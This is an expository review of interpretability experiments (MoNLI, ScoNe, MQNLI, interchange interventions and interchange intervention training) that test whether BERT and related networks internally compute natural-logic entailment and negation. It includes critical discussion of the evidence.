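1. Set *lexrel* to the relation between the swapped words, which is either forward or reverse entailment.
2. If the sentences contain "not", return the opposite of *lexrel*.
3. Otherwise, return *lexrel*.

The label is "entailment" if INFER returns forward entailment and "neutral" if it returns reverse entailment. The second step applies only two rows of the projectivity signature of "not". INFER is enough for MoNLI, although it has no exclusion relations or joins and checks whether "not" is present without determining which words it applies to.

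Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that INFER only restates how they built the dataset. Any network that labels every MoNLI example correctly matches INFER's outputs, so the interesting question is whether the network also computes *lexrel* internally.

### Behaviour before and after training on negation

They tested four networks. The simplest, a bag of words, combines the vectors of a sentence's words and ignores their order. A BiLSTM reads each sentence in both directions, and ESIM also matches words across the two sentences. BERT is a transformer with 12 layers, pre-trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text. They trained all four on SNLI. The last two columns give accuracy after fine-tuning (further training) on some of the negated pairs.

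| Network | SNLI | Plain pairs | Negated pairs | SNLI after fine-tuning | Negated test pairs after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 65.9% | 95.5% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 74.6% | 93.5% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 56.9% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

Before fine-tuning, BERT scored 94.4% on pairs without negation and 2.2% on pairs with it, far below chance. A network that used the relations between words but ignored "not" would produce the same pattern.

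SNLI does little to teach a network about negation, since only 38 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. Geiger and colleagues added MNLI, a second large dataset with about 18,000 such examples, and got almost the same results. They point out that even those examples may not depend on monotonicity.

Later networks of the same family also fail. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, trained larger versions of BERT and its relative RoBERTa on SNLI, and each scored 6.0% on the negated pairs. Training directly on negation datasets such as MoNLI raised their scores to nearly perfect, so networks can evidently learn the pattern, but ordinary NLI training data does not teach it. Generative models without such training also struggled for a while. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, found that most of the models they prompted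 did worse than chance on NLI with negation.

### The split by words

A network could pass an ordinary test on MoNLI by memorising a label for each pair of words under "not". To prevent this, Geiger and colleagues divided the negated pairs so that no swapped word in the training set appeared as a swapped word in the test set. They considered the task hard but fair, because BERT's score on the plain pairs suggested that it had already learned the word relations, and the fine-tuning data included other words with the same relations under "not". BERT then had to apply the reversal to new words.

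They fine-tuned each network on increasing amounts of data and kept the version with the best average accuracy on the SNLI and MoNLI test sets. Choosing a version by its test accuracy inflates the scores a little, but cannot explain a rise from 2.2% to 90.0%. BERT was also the only network to keep its accuracy on SNLI.

Most of the knowledge about words seems to come from pre-training. A pre-trained BERT that was never trained on SNLI reached 96.7% on the negated test pairs, while a BERT with no pre-training of any kind reached 62.3%. Geiger and colleagues take the second score, which is poor but above chance, as a sign that some statistical quirks in MoNLI help models predict the answers.

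They still called this evidence weak, because nothing formally connects success on a generalisation task with any particular structure inside the network. The table supports their view, since the bag of words scored higher than BERT on the negated test pairs even though it cannot represent which words a "not" applies to.

A perfect score on this split also doesn't show that a network checks for negation. Every example in the fine-tuning and test sets contains "not", so a network can score perfectly by always reversing the word relation. The large losses on SNLI suggest that ESIM and the bag of words may have learned a rule this crude. BERT's steady SNLI score makes this less likely for BERT. Testing it on the plain pairs again after fine-tuning would have checked this directly, but the published results include no such score.

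A later dataset shows how much of the theory a model can fail to learn from MoNLI. She, Bowman and colleagues (2023) built *ScoNe* by rewriting each negated MoNLI pair in six versions with zero, one or two negations, only some of which apply to the swapped noun. They then tested DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, after training it on general NLI data and MoNLI.

| Negations in the sentence | Accuracy |
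|---|---|
| None | 96.2% |
| One, not applying to the noun | 87.5% |
| One, applying to the noun | 100.0% |
| Two, only one applying to the noun | 100.0% |
| Two, neither applying to the noun | 99.5% |
| Two, both applying to the noun | 8.9% |

Because two reversals cancel out, "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" behaves like a sentence with no negation, and DeBERTa got over 90% of such examples wrong. Its behaviour fits the rule "reverse if any negation applies to the noun". That rule is better than INFER, which would also reverse when the negation applies to something else, but it is not the general rule. Adding ScoNe's own training examples brought every score to 100%. DeBERTa isn't the network whose internals Geiger and colleagues examined, but its errors are a reason not to treat success on MoNLI as mastery of projectivity.

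### Thirty-six places to look

The structural tests used only the fine-tuned BERT. For each token of its input (a word, a piece of a word or a special marker), BERT computes a vector at each of its 12 layers. Geiger and colleagues considered the vectors for three tokens, which gave 36 candidate locations: the swapped word in the premise, the swapped word in the hypothesis, and the marker at the start of the input, whose final vector BERT uses for classification. They assumed that BERT stores *lexrel* at the same location for every example and uses the whole vector there to represent it.

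They first trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict *lexrel* and INFER's final output from the vectors. A powerful probe can score well by memorising, so they also measured selectivity, a probe's accuracy minus that of a similar probe trained on arbitrary labels. With two labels, the second probe should get at least half right by chance, so selectivity can't go much above 50 percentage points.

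The probe results were consistent with BERT storing *lexrel*, but could not show whether BERT uses it.

### Trees, elms, pugs and dogs

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses its representation of *lexrel* to compute the label. Suppose the base example has the premise "The park does not have trees" and the hypothesis "The park does not have elms". Elms are trees, so *lexrel* is reverse entailment, which "not" flips to give the label "entailment". The source example has the premise "The girl likes pugs" and the hypothesis "The girl likes dogs". Its *lexrel* is forward entailment, and with no negation to flip it, the label is also "entailment".

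| Run of INFER | *lexrel* | "not" present? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: trees, elms | reverse entailment | yes | entailment |
| Source: pugs, dogs | forward entailment | no | entailment |
| Base, with *lexrel* from the source | forward entailment | yes | neutral |

Without intervention, BERT answers "entailment" for both the base and source inputs. If a location in BERT stores *lexrel*, copying that location's vector from the source run into the base run should change the answer to "neutral".

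This case is a demanding test because the answer would be "entailment" whether the location had no effect or carried the source's final label.

Many other swaps are easier to pass. Suppose the source is negated as well: "The girl does not like pugs" and "The girl does not like dogs". Its *lexrel* is still forward entailment, so INFER still predicts "neutral" after the swap. But the source's own label is now "neutral" too, so a vector that carried only the label would also pass. Within the negated pairs, and within the plain pairs, *lexrel* and the label always determine each other. Only swaps between a negated pair and a plain pair can show which of the two the vector carries.

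*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by including swaps in which copying the source's label would give the wrong answer, and scoring each location on its worst result across the kinds of swap.

### Seven million swaps and four subsets

Testing every ordered pair of examples at one location takes 2,678², or about 7.2 million, interventions. Testing all 36 locations would have taken about 258 million, too many for Geiger and colleagues to run. They therefore tried random interventions at every location and ran the full set only at the most promising one, the third-layer vector above the swapped word in the hypothesis sentence.

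BERT did not match INFER on every swap, so they looked for subsets of MoNLI on which it did. They treated each example as a point and joined two points if BERT matched INFER on the swap in both directions. Such a subset is then a clique, a set of points that are all joined to one another.

Finding the largest clique in a graph this size can be infeasible, so they used a greedy search. It first discards the examples with the fewest successful swaps that change the answer, until every remaining example has at least a threshold number of them. It then keeps discarding the example with the fewest successful swaps of any kind until only a clique is left. They tried thresholds from 1 to 10 and kept the best results.

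The search found four separate subsets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. To see whether chance could produce them, Geiger and colleagues imagined a graph with the same 2,678 points in which a coin flip decides whether to join each two points. The expected number of cliques of size k in such a graph is

C(2678, k) × 2^(−k(k − 1)/2)

where C(2678, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples. (The minus sign is missing from the printed formula, but the reported figures need it.) For any k above 20, the expected number is below 10⁻⁸. For k = 37, the size of the smallest subset, it is about 10⁻¹¹⁷.

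This rules out the possibility that the swaps merely scrambled BERT's answers. It is less useful against other explanations, because real failures would not look like independent coin flips. If a location had no effect, every swap there between two examples with the same *lexrel* would pass. In a network that labelled MoNLI perfectly, this would produce cliques of 1,339 examples, far larger than any Geiger and colleagues found.

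They saw this problem and required each subset to contain both values of *lexrel*. But a subset with 97 examples of one value and one of the other would meet that requirement, as would a subset made up entirely of negated pairs, where *lexrel* and the label coincide. Subset size is therefore a rough guide at best. A better guide would be the number of swaps within the subset that changed the answer, especially those between negated and plain pairs.

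The largest subset also contains unusually few hyponyms. Its 98 examples use only 13 of the 69 in MoNLI, while a random sample of the same size regularly contains more than 30. Geiger and colleagues say it is hard to know exactly what this reveals about BERT. The vector may hold something tied to particular families of words, whereas INFER's variable should work the same way for every word, since it records only which of two relations holds.

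### How much "partially" covers

The published conclusion is that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation". The largest subset covers 3.7% of MoNLI. The four subsets together cover 9.1%, but that total is a generous measure of the support for this conclusion, because a swap between examples from different subsets may fail.

The search also chose these examples after the fact, using the same swaps that then counted as evidence. No rule specified in advance which examples would belong, and nobody tested whether new sentences with the same words would behave the same way. The graph included the negated pairs that BERT had seen in fine-tuning. So the result does not let anyone predict whether BERT will use *lexrel* on the next sentence, and such predictions are much of what one would want from an algorithmic explanation.

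Geiger and colleagues reply that the small subsets are no evidence that BERT lacks a more general representation, because their search was incomplete. They fully tested only one location, and BERT might represent the relation elsewhere. It might also use parts of several vectors, which swapping one whole vector would miss, but checking every combination of vector elements would be computationally impossible. Even at the location they chose, a greedy search can overlook a larger clique.

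These replies are correct, but they only make 98 a lower bound. The network could use *lexrel* almost everywhere or only for a few families of nouns. Deciding between these possibilities takes a better search, which a later reanalysis of MoNLI attempted using learned alignments.

The percentage is also not the share of swaps that succeeded. A subset of 98 examples accounts for 9,604 of the 7.2 million swaps, and many of the others may have succeeded too. If each example failed with only a few partners, most swaps would work and the largest clique could still be small.

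Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe the choice as a trade-off between how many inputs an algorithm explains and how faithfully it explains them, which they measure by interchange intervention accuracy. The 2020 search required perfect agreement and so covered only a small number of inputs. A looser standard would have covered more of MoNLI, but some swaps would have failed.

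Their own experiment also suggests what a partial match can mean. They trained GPT-2 to add three numbers and tested each layer for the various partial sums. In the middle layers, no partial sum fitted perfectly, though "first plus second" fitted better than the alternatives. They concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, and proposed describing it with several algorithms, each covering some of the inputs. We can't tell from the four subsets whether BERT is similar, using *lexrel* on some examples and something else on the rest, or uses an imperfect version of *lexrel* on all of them.

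### A bolder draft

The paper's draft title from April to July 2020 was *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization*. Geiger and colleagues wrote in the draft that BERT's internal representations show "a strikingly high level" of modularity, and called the four subsets "conclusive evidence that BERT creates modular representations". They used "modular" to mean that one internal vector represents the pair of swapped words and that replacing the vector has the same effect as replacing the words.

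The draft's test compared two runs of BERT, without using INFER. In the example above, one would first run BERT on the base sentences with "pugs" and "dogs" substituted in, which gives "The park does not have pugs" and "The park does not have dogs". One would then run BERT on the original base with the vector copied from the source. If the two answers agreed, the examples interchanged.

The draft's test and the published one make the same prediction whenever BERT labels the rewritten sentences correctly. But the draft's test also counts a success when BERT mislabels them and the copied vector produces the same mistake. It can therefore show that the effect of the two words passes through one place without showing that BERT treats them as natural logic requires.

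The draft and the published paper both report subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, so the more cautious wording did not come from weaker intervention results. BERT's reported accuracy on the negated test pairs did change, from 94.5% to 90.0%. The published paper is more specific than the draft because it names an algorithm and a variable, but it claims a match only on subsets of the data.

The published title also drops the word "underlies", which was the hardest part of the old title to defend. To show that modular representations explain BERT's success on new words, one would want to find them missing in a network that fails on new words, or to damage them and see the success disappear. Geiger and colleagues examined the inside of only one network, which succeeded. The plural "models" in the published title therefore goes further than their interventions do.

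Later papers did not always keep the qualification. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) cites the interchange result as evidence that NLI models represent the relations between concepts "quite well" and use them to predict the label. Doan and colleagues (2026) describe the 2020 experiment more carefully, as a test of whether BERT partially implements an algorithm that links word relations and negation.

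## Nested quantifiers: the MQNLI experiments, 2019 to 2021

MoNLI tests a single step of natural logic. Testing whether a network chains these steps, from words to phrases to whole sentences, requires sentences in which several operators interact. Geiger and colleagues built such a dataset in 2019, a year before the MoNLI experiment. In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on it and searched BERT's layers for the intermediate relations.

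### The sentences

Every sentence in the dataset, now known as Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), has the same nine slots: quantifier, adjective, noun, negation, adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun. "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" leaves the negation and the second adjective empty. The quantifiers are "some", "every", "no" and "not every", and the only negation is "does not". Each of the other slots has 100 possible words. The adjectives, the adverb and the negation are optional, and a special token marks an empty slot. Earlier operators always take scope over later ones, so no sentence is ambiguous. The template yields more than 10²⁶ pairs of premise and hypothesis.

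Geiger and colleagues wanted all the difficulty in MQNLI to come from how quantifiers, negation and modifiers combine, so the words themselves carry almost no information about entailment. If two nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs fill the same slot in the premise and the hypothesis, they are either identical or unrelated, so there are no pairs like "dog" and "animal". Inclusion arises only from optional modifiers, as between "tall kid" and "kid". The 2019 networks received arbitrary tokens instead of English words. An earlier version of the project, *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences* (2018), had found that most networks lose information about individual nouns and verbs as they build a vector for the sentence.

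Geiger and colleagues labeled each pair by translating both sentences into first-order logic and running a theorem prover. In a random sample, more than 99% of the aligned phrases would be unrelated, and even after they corrected for that, 98% of the sentence pairs were neutral. They therefore drew equal numbers of entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs, so random guessing gives 33% accuracy.

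Geiger and colleagues point out that, because of the simple vocabulary, the total number of times "no", "not every" and "does not" appear in the two sentences is even if the premise entails the hypothesis and odd if the premise contradicts it.

This follows from the case where exactly one thing falls under the nouns and adjectives of both sentences. In that case "some kid" and "every kid" are equivalent, and so are "no kid" and "not every kid". Each sentence then means only that this one thing does, or does not do, something to itself, and each negative word switches the sentence from one meaning to the other. If both sentences have an even number of negatives, or both have an odd number, they can be true together, so they do not contradict each other. If one number is even and the other odd, the premise can be true while the hypothesis is false, so there is no entailment.

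A program that only counted negatives and never answered "neutral" would therefore get two thirds of a balanced test set right.

### Composition trees

Geiger and colleagues describe the correct procedure as a composition tree. Each node has a set of possible values, and each node above the bottom row has a function that computes its value from the nodes directly below it. Arithmetic fits the same format, with numbers as values and operations such as addition as functions. In MQNLI, the bottom row holds the 18 words or empty slots of the two sentences, paired by position. Higher nodes hold semantic relations between phrases or the joint projectivity signature of a pair of operators.

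An example pair is the premise "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and the hypothesis "No tall kid does not kick some large rock". Because "does not" takes scope over "some", the hypothesis means that every tall kid kicks at least one large rock.

| Phrase in the premise | Phrase in the hypothesis | Operators applied | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| tall kid | tall kid | none | equivalence |
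| happily kicks | kicks | none | forward entailment |
| rock | large rock | none | reverse entailment |
| happily kicks every rock | kicks some large rock | "every" and "some" | forward entailment |
| happily kicks every rock | does not kick some large rock | nothing and "not" | alternation |
| the whole premise | the whole hypothesis | "every" and "no" | forward entailment |

Each relation in the lower half of the table depends only on the operators in its own row and on relations in earlier rows. For example, the relation in the fourth row depends on the relations for the verbs and the object nouns, but not on the words themselves. Anyone who kicks every rock also kicks some large rock, since large rocks exist. Negating the phrase on the right turns forward entailment into alternation, because nobody can both kick every rock and kick no large rock.

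The four quantifiers form 16 ordered pairs, and each needs a joint signature. Geiger and colleagues worked out the signatures for "some" and "every" by hand and derived the rest by treating "no" as "not some". Their extension of MacCartney and Manning's theory consists of six entries. When "some" is aligned with "every", in either order, negation, alternation and cover in the second argument pass through unchanged.

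The last row of the table uses one of these entries. The phrases "happily kicks every rock" and "does not kick some large rock" are in alternation. Adding "every tall kid" before the first and "some tall kid" before the second produces two sentences that are also in alternation. Changing "some tall kid" to "no tall kid" negates the second sentence, and alternation followed by negation gives forward entailment.

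### Fair and unfair tests

A network that fails on new sentences may be unable to learn the general rule, or its training data may not have contained enough information to identify the rule. To rule out the second explanation, Geiger and colleagues used a very simple learner to define when a split between training and test data is fair. The learner receives the tree and training examples with the correct value at every node. At each node it fills in a lookup table, recording which output goes with which inputs. The split is fair if this learner then gets everything right, which will happen if the training data includes every possible input to each function in the tree at least once.

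They illustrate the idea with eight sentences of propositional logic. Each has the form A ⇒ B ("if A then B"), where A is true or false and B is true, false, "not true" or "not false".

| Training sentences | Test sentences |
|---|---|
| true ⇒ false | true ⇒ not true |
| true ⇒ not false | true ⇒ true |
| false ⇒ not true | false ⇒ not false |
| false ⇒ true | false ⇒ false |

The test sentence "true ⇒ not true" never occurs in training. But the learner has seen in "false ⇒ not true" that "not true" is false, and in "true ⇒ false" that a conditional with a true first part and a false second part is false. Combining these two facts gives the right answer. Four sentences are enough to learn all eight because the value of a conditional depends only on the truth values of its parts, not on how the sentence expresses them.

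By this standard, some earlier tests of networks on logic were unfair. In 2018 Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema tested whether networks could recognise de Morgan equivalences between quantified sentences after training on data that contained none. Geiger and colleagues show that only the held-out sentences contained the information needed to learn how the pairs "all" and "no", and "not all" and "some", interact with equivalence and negation. No learner could have learned this from the training data, so the networks' failure did not count against them.

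The algorithm that generates MQNLI has a difficulty setting. In the hardest split, used in most of what follows, the training data covers every possible input to each function but restricts which words produce those inputs in which contexts, as in the table above. The test sentences combine familiar parts in ways that never occurred in training. Progressively easier splits repeat the necessary information in more combinations, until a model can do well on the test by memorising.

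Fairness in this sense is defined relative to a given tree. The simple learner is told how the words group together and needs the value at every node, whereas a network has to learn the grouping itself. Geiger and colleagues therefore gave the networks labels for phrases as well as sentences. Each sentence pair came with 11 shorter pairs, such as "rock" and "large rock", each labelled with the semantic relation between its two members. Only the nodes for the two pairs of quantifiers and the pair of negations had no labels, and the values at those nodes just record which operators occur.

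### Standard networks against aligned trees

Geiger and colleagues trained six kinds of network on 500,000 examples of the hardest split and tested them on 10,000 new ones. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Network | How it combines the two sentences | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | averages the word vectors of each sentence | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| TreeNN | builds a separate tree for each sentence | 67.0% | 53.7% |
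| LSTM | reads each sentence word by word | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| LSTM with attention | also compares words across sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN | builds one tree for both sentences | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | the same, with a more flexible function at each node | 99.9% | 90.3% |

The first four networks, all standard designs at the time, scored between 47% and 54%. Counting negatives would have scored 67%, so they did not reliably learn even that. The LSTM scored 98.4% on its training data, so it could memorise half a million examples without learning a rule that generalised. Doubling the size of the networks' vectors made almost no difference.

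Geiger and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks' architectures. The bag of words, the TreeNN and the plain LSTM compress each sentence into one vector before comparing the two, whereas natural logic compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The LSTM with attention can match individual words, but it cannot repeat the comparison for larger and larger phrases. The two successful networks can repeat it because Geiger and colleagues built the aligned tree into them.

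That explanation fits the scores, but it also means we can learn little from the successful networks about whether a network would find the tree without being given it. The CompTreeNN had to learn only the function at each node, and its results still varied widely from run to run. Without the phrase labels, all six networks failed the hardest split, as expected if the task is fair only with those labels. Geiger and colleagues ended by hoping for a general-purpose network that could learn this kind of composition without a built-in tree.

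### BERT learns the task

Two years later Geiger, Lu and colleagues found one. They fine-tuned BERT on the hardest split and compared it with a BiLSTM trained from scratch.

| Network | Test accuracy on the hardest split |
|---|---|
| BERT | 88.5% |
| BERT without labels for phrases | 54.5% |
| BERT without pre-training | about 49% |
| BiLSTM | 46.3% |

Geiger, Lu and colleagues describe BERT's performance as state of the art, but their results table omits the CompTreeNTN, which had averaged 90.3% in 2019. BERT's score is still the more interesting of the two, because the model's design does not specify which words to align or how to group them.

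BERT needed both pre-training and the phrase labels. If either was missing, it performed only as well as the standard networks of 2019. Pre-training on ordinary text presumably taught it something about words like "every" and "not", and Geiger, Lu and colleagues split "not every" and "does not" into separate words so that it could use this knowledge. The phrase labels are the values that natural logic computes at the intermediate nodes of the tree, so BERT's training data contained the theory's intermediate results.

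### Fourteen variables, one at a time

The candidate algorithm is the composition tree, written as a causal model. It has 14 variables between the words and the final label. Six hold relations between single words in the same slot, and five hold relations between phrases. The other three record the two pairs of quantifiers and the pair of negations.

A complete test would align all 14 variables with places in BERT at once, then swap any combination of them. Geiger, Lu and colleagues could not do this because there are too many possible alignments. Even with each variable fixed to one position in the sentence, choosing among 11 layers for each of the 14 variables gives 11¹⁴, or about 380 trillion, alignments. Requiring each phrase to be in a later layer than its parts would rule out many of these but still leave far too many to try.

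So they made 14 simpler algorithms, each with a single intermediate variable. The algorithm for the object noun phrase, for example, computes the relation between the two object noun phrases ("rock" and "large rock" above) and then computes the label in one step from that relation and the remaining words. The simpler algorithm makes the same prediction as the full one whenever an experimenter sets that relation by hand, because in a tree the object nouns and their adjectives can affect the label only through the relation between the phrases they form.

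For each variable, Geiger, Lu and colleagues chose a few positions in the sentence where BERT might store it and tested them at 11 of BERT's 12 layers. They skipped the last layer because, at that layer, only the vector at the marker that starts the input affects the answer. The 154 combinations of variable and layer averaged 1.15 hours each, or about a week of computing in total.

### Happy bakers and tall singers

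A worked example of one swap shows what BERT had to do to pass the tests. Suppose the base premise is "Some happy baker eats every cake" and the base hypothesis is "No baker eats every cake". The variable to test is the relation between the subject noun phrases. Here that relation is forward entailment, because every happy baker is a baker.

MacCartney and Manning's join table gives the relation between "Some happy baker eats every cake" and "No baker eats every cake". The first sentence entails "Some baker eats every cake", which is the negation of the second. Forward entailment joined with negation gives alternation, so the label is "contradiction".

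The source pairs the premise "Every singer sees some rock" with the hypothesis "Every tall singer sees some rock". The relation between the subject noun phrases, "singer" and "tall singer", is reverse entailment. "Every" is downward monotone in its first argument, so the premise entails the hypothesis.

| Run of the algorithm | Subject noun phrases | Subject quantifiers | Relation between sentences | Label |
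|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: bakers | forward entailment | "some" and "no" | alternation | contradiction |
| Source: singers | reverse entailment | "every" and "every" | forward entailment | entailment |
| Base, with the noun-phrase relation from the source | reverse entailment | "some" and "no" | cover | neutral |

In the last row, reverse entailment joined with negation gives cover, which counts as neutral. The sentences "Some baker eats every cake" and "No happy baker eats every cake" confirm this, since both are true if the only baker who eats every cake is gloomy.

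If BERT stores the noun-phrase relation at some location, copying that location's vector from the singers example to the bakers example should change BERT's answer for the bakers from "contradiction" to "neutral". If the location has no effect, the answer should stay "contradiction", and if it carries the final label of the singers example, the answer should change to "entailment".

Most swaps are less demanding, and many are easier than a three-way choice because the rule about counting negatives excludes one label. Swapping a relation between noun phrases leaves every "no", "not every" and "does not" in place. The bakers example contains one negative, so the natural logic label can only be "contradiction" or "neutral", whatever relation the swap puts in. A network that had learned to count negatives would already have excluded "entailment", and the swap would test only how it decides whether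 a pair is neutral. By contrast, swapping the negation variable can change the count from odd to even and so turn a contradiction into an entailment.

### The clique measure

Geiger, Lu and colleagues ran the swaps on 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. As in the MoNLI experiment, they scored each location by the largest clique they could find, a set of examples in which every swap gives the predicted answer.

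Under their rule, at least one swap in a clique must be "impactful", meaning that the algorithm predicts a change in the label. The object noun phrases can stand in only four relations, so at least 250 of the 1,000 examples must share the same relation. Without the rule, a location with no effect on BERT would therefore score at least 25%.

| Network | Variable | Largest clique, as a share of the examples |
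|---|---|---|
| BERT | Relation between object noun phrases | 38.3% |
| BERT | Negation | 21.4% |
| BERT | Most other variables | 5% to 14% |
| BiLSTM | Range across variables | 0.4% to 2.5% |

BERT's best clique contains 383 examples, and the BiLSTM's contain between 4 and 25. In a coin-flip graph of 1,000 examples, the kind used as the comparison for MoNLI, the largest clique would have about 15 members. The BiLSTM's results are therefore close to chance, while BERT's are well above it.

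The share for the object noun phrase is not comparable with the 2020 figure for MoNLI, though it is ten times the 3.7% that the largest subset covered there. The 2020 search included examples that BERT had got wrong, which can never belong to a clique because swapping such an example with itself leaves the answer wrong. The networks, tasks and labels also differed.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues also trained probes on the same locations. For relations between single words such as nouns and verbs, the probes were almost 100% accurate nearly everywhere in BERT, but selectivity was high only in the last few layers because a probe could memorise the word pairs in the lower ones. For quantifiers and negation, selectivity was close to zero at every layer, since there are so few pairs of these words that a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for all of them. The probes therefore gave almost no evidence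 about negation, the variable with the second-best intervention result.

The experiments also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer. In pairs of sentences that differed in a single slot, the differing words contributed more than those in a randomly chosen slot. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show which relation BERT computes from the differing words.

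### Rival structures

Geiger, Lu and colleagues also scored rival algorithms whose structures differ from the natural logic tree, because a large clique would be weaker evidence if any reasonable algorithm produced one. The closest rival reached 37.2%, compared with 38.3% for the object noun phrase.

The natural logic variable scored higher, but by only 11 examples in 1,000, and another sample might well reverse the order. This measure should also produce a narrow margin when two structures have much in common, because they then predict the same answer after most swaps, and the same examples tend to form a clique for both. Scoring BERT only on the swaps where the two structures predict different answers would show which structure it follows. The clique sizes mix those swaps with a much larger number that both structures get right.

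The comparison supports the weaker conclusion that, on more than a third of the examples, a location in BERT behaves as if it held a summary of the object noun phrases. It remains unclear whether this summary is exactly the one natural logic prescribes.

### What the cliques leave open

Geiger, Lu and colleagues concluded that BERT realises parts of the natural logic model's causal structure and that its representations encode the compositional structure of MQNLI. The first claim is well supported if "parts" means individual variables on some of the examples. The second is harder to defend, for several reasons. These are this report's own analysis, and the researchers discuss them only where a reply appears below.

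A clique of 383 examples contains 73,153 pairs, and the impactful condition requires only one pair whose label should change. A location that affected only a few examples could therefore pass with a clique made up almost entirely of swaps that change nothing. None of the BiLSTM's locations produced a large clique, which is some evidence that this doesn't happen easily, but the BiLSTM is a weak control because it never learned the task. A better control would be a network that does as well as BERT using a method known to differ from natural logic. Geiger, Lu and colleagues also plotted how often swaps succeeded when the label should change, and those success rates are easier to interpret than the headline figures.

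Restricting the test to correct answers also hides part of the mismatch. Natural logic labels every MQNLI pair correctly, so BERT cannot be carrying out the algorithm faithfully on the 11.5% of test examples that it gets wrong. Leaving these examples out is reasonable when the aim is to explain how BERT succeeds, but an algorithm that also explained BERT's mistakes would be a better account of the network.

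A more serious problem is that the single-variable tests do not show that BERT computes the whole tree. If the relation between object noun phrases passed its test at layer 8, and the relation between the verb phrases that contain them passed at layer 4, each result would be sound by itself. But BERT could not have computed the second relation from the first, because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The tests also do not have to succeed on the same sentences. The clique for object noun phrases has 383 members and the one for negation has 214, so the two might share no examples. The theory is compositional because the output of one step is the input to the next, and no experiment on a single variable can confirm that BERT works this way. Geiger, Lu and colleagues accurately claim to have found only parts of the structure, but those parts do not include the connections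 between variables.

The experiments also face a charge of circularity, because BERT was trained on labels derived from natural logic for 11 of the 14 variables, and the experimenters then looked for those variables inside it. It would be surprising if they had found nothing. Geiger and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that the labels were needed because, without them, the data does not determine the intermediate functions, and a failure would prove nothing about the network. That justifies the labels in a test of what a network can learn, but not in a test of whether networks arrive at natural logic unprompted.

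This objection has limits. During training, BERT had to output the relation between phrases like "happy baker" and "baker" with the rest of the sentence masked, but it did not have to compute or use that relation when processing a full sentence. The BiLSTM trained on the same phrase labels and showed almost no sign of the structure, so the labels alone don't produce it. BERT's second-best result was for negation, one of the three variables that had no labels, although this is weaker evidence than it might seem because the variable only records whether each sentence contains "does not". The labels for full sentences came from first-order logic and a theorem prover, which do not depend on natural logic.

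One of the easier MQNLI splits would allow a cleaner test, because its training data is redundant enough that a network might learn the task from sentence labels alone, as both aligned trees did in 2019. If BERT also succeeded without phrase labels, and the same variables then appeared in the same layers, it could not have learned the theory from the training data. Later researchers mostly used the natural logic tree explicitly as a training target instead, adjusting the network until its internal states matched the tree.

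## Training the network or the alignment to fit the theory

In the searches of 2020 and 2021, BERT matched natural logic on only a minority of examples. Either BERT mostly computes something else, or the experimenters swapped the wrong parts of it. Two later methods replace the search with optimisation, gradually adjusting numbers to reduce the difference between the network's answer after a swap and the algorithm's answer. Interchange intervention training fixes the location of the swap in advance and adjusts the network. Distributed alignment search leaves the network unchanged and adjusts which part of a vector to swap.

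### Training a network to pass the test

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the interchange test into a training objective. The experimenter picks a variable V in the algorithm C and a location L in the network N. Over all pairs of a base a and a source a′, the loss is

Σ Loss(C[V ← a′](a), N[L ← a′](a))

The first term is the algorithm's answer after the swap, and the second is the network's. Training changes the network's weights to reduce this sum, usually together with the ordinary loss on unmodified inputs. Because the vector at L comes from the source run, each pair corrects the weights below L through both the base run and the source run.

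If the loss reaches zero, the network gives the algorithm's answer after every swap, and the algorithm with that one variable is a causal abstraction of the network. The loss can stay above zero even when this is true, because the network can give the right answer every time without assigning it a probability of 1.

A tiny network for "p and q" shows that a network can give the right answers with the wrong structure. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its hidden units are H₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and H₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. The candidate algorithm copies p into one variable and q into another, then combines them. The proposed locations of these two variables are H₁ and H₂.

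| Run | H₁ | H₂ | Sum | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: p false, q true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false | false |
| Source: p true, q false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false | false |
| Base, with H₁ from the source | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | false | true |

The network fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps. After one training update on a failed swap, all 32 succeed and the four ordinary answers stay the same. No real input produces the pair of values in the last row, so the network is never in that state during ordinary training.

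### BERT trained on part of the natural logic tree

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT on the hardest split of MQNLI. The one variable they chose from the composition tree is the relation between the two verb phrases with their objects. In one of their examples, the premise is that every baker happily eats some stale bread, and the hypothesis is that some angry baker does not eat some bread. The variable's value is forward entailment, the relation between "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread". The algorithm computes the label, "contradiction", from that value and the remaining words.

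They assigned this variable to the vector above the verb in the premise and tried six layers from 0 to 10. The training data had 500,000 full sentence pairs and none of the phrase labels that BERT had needed in 2021. Each round of training used a million swaps, made by pairing each of 50,000 bases with 20 sources. They tried to choose the sources so that half the swaps would change the label.

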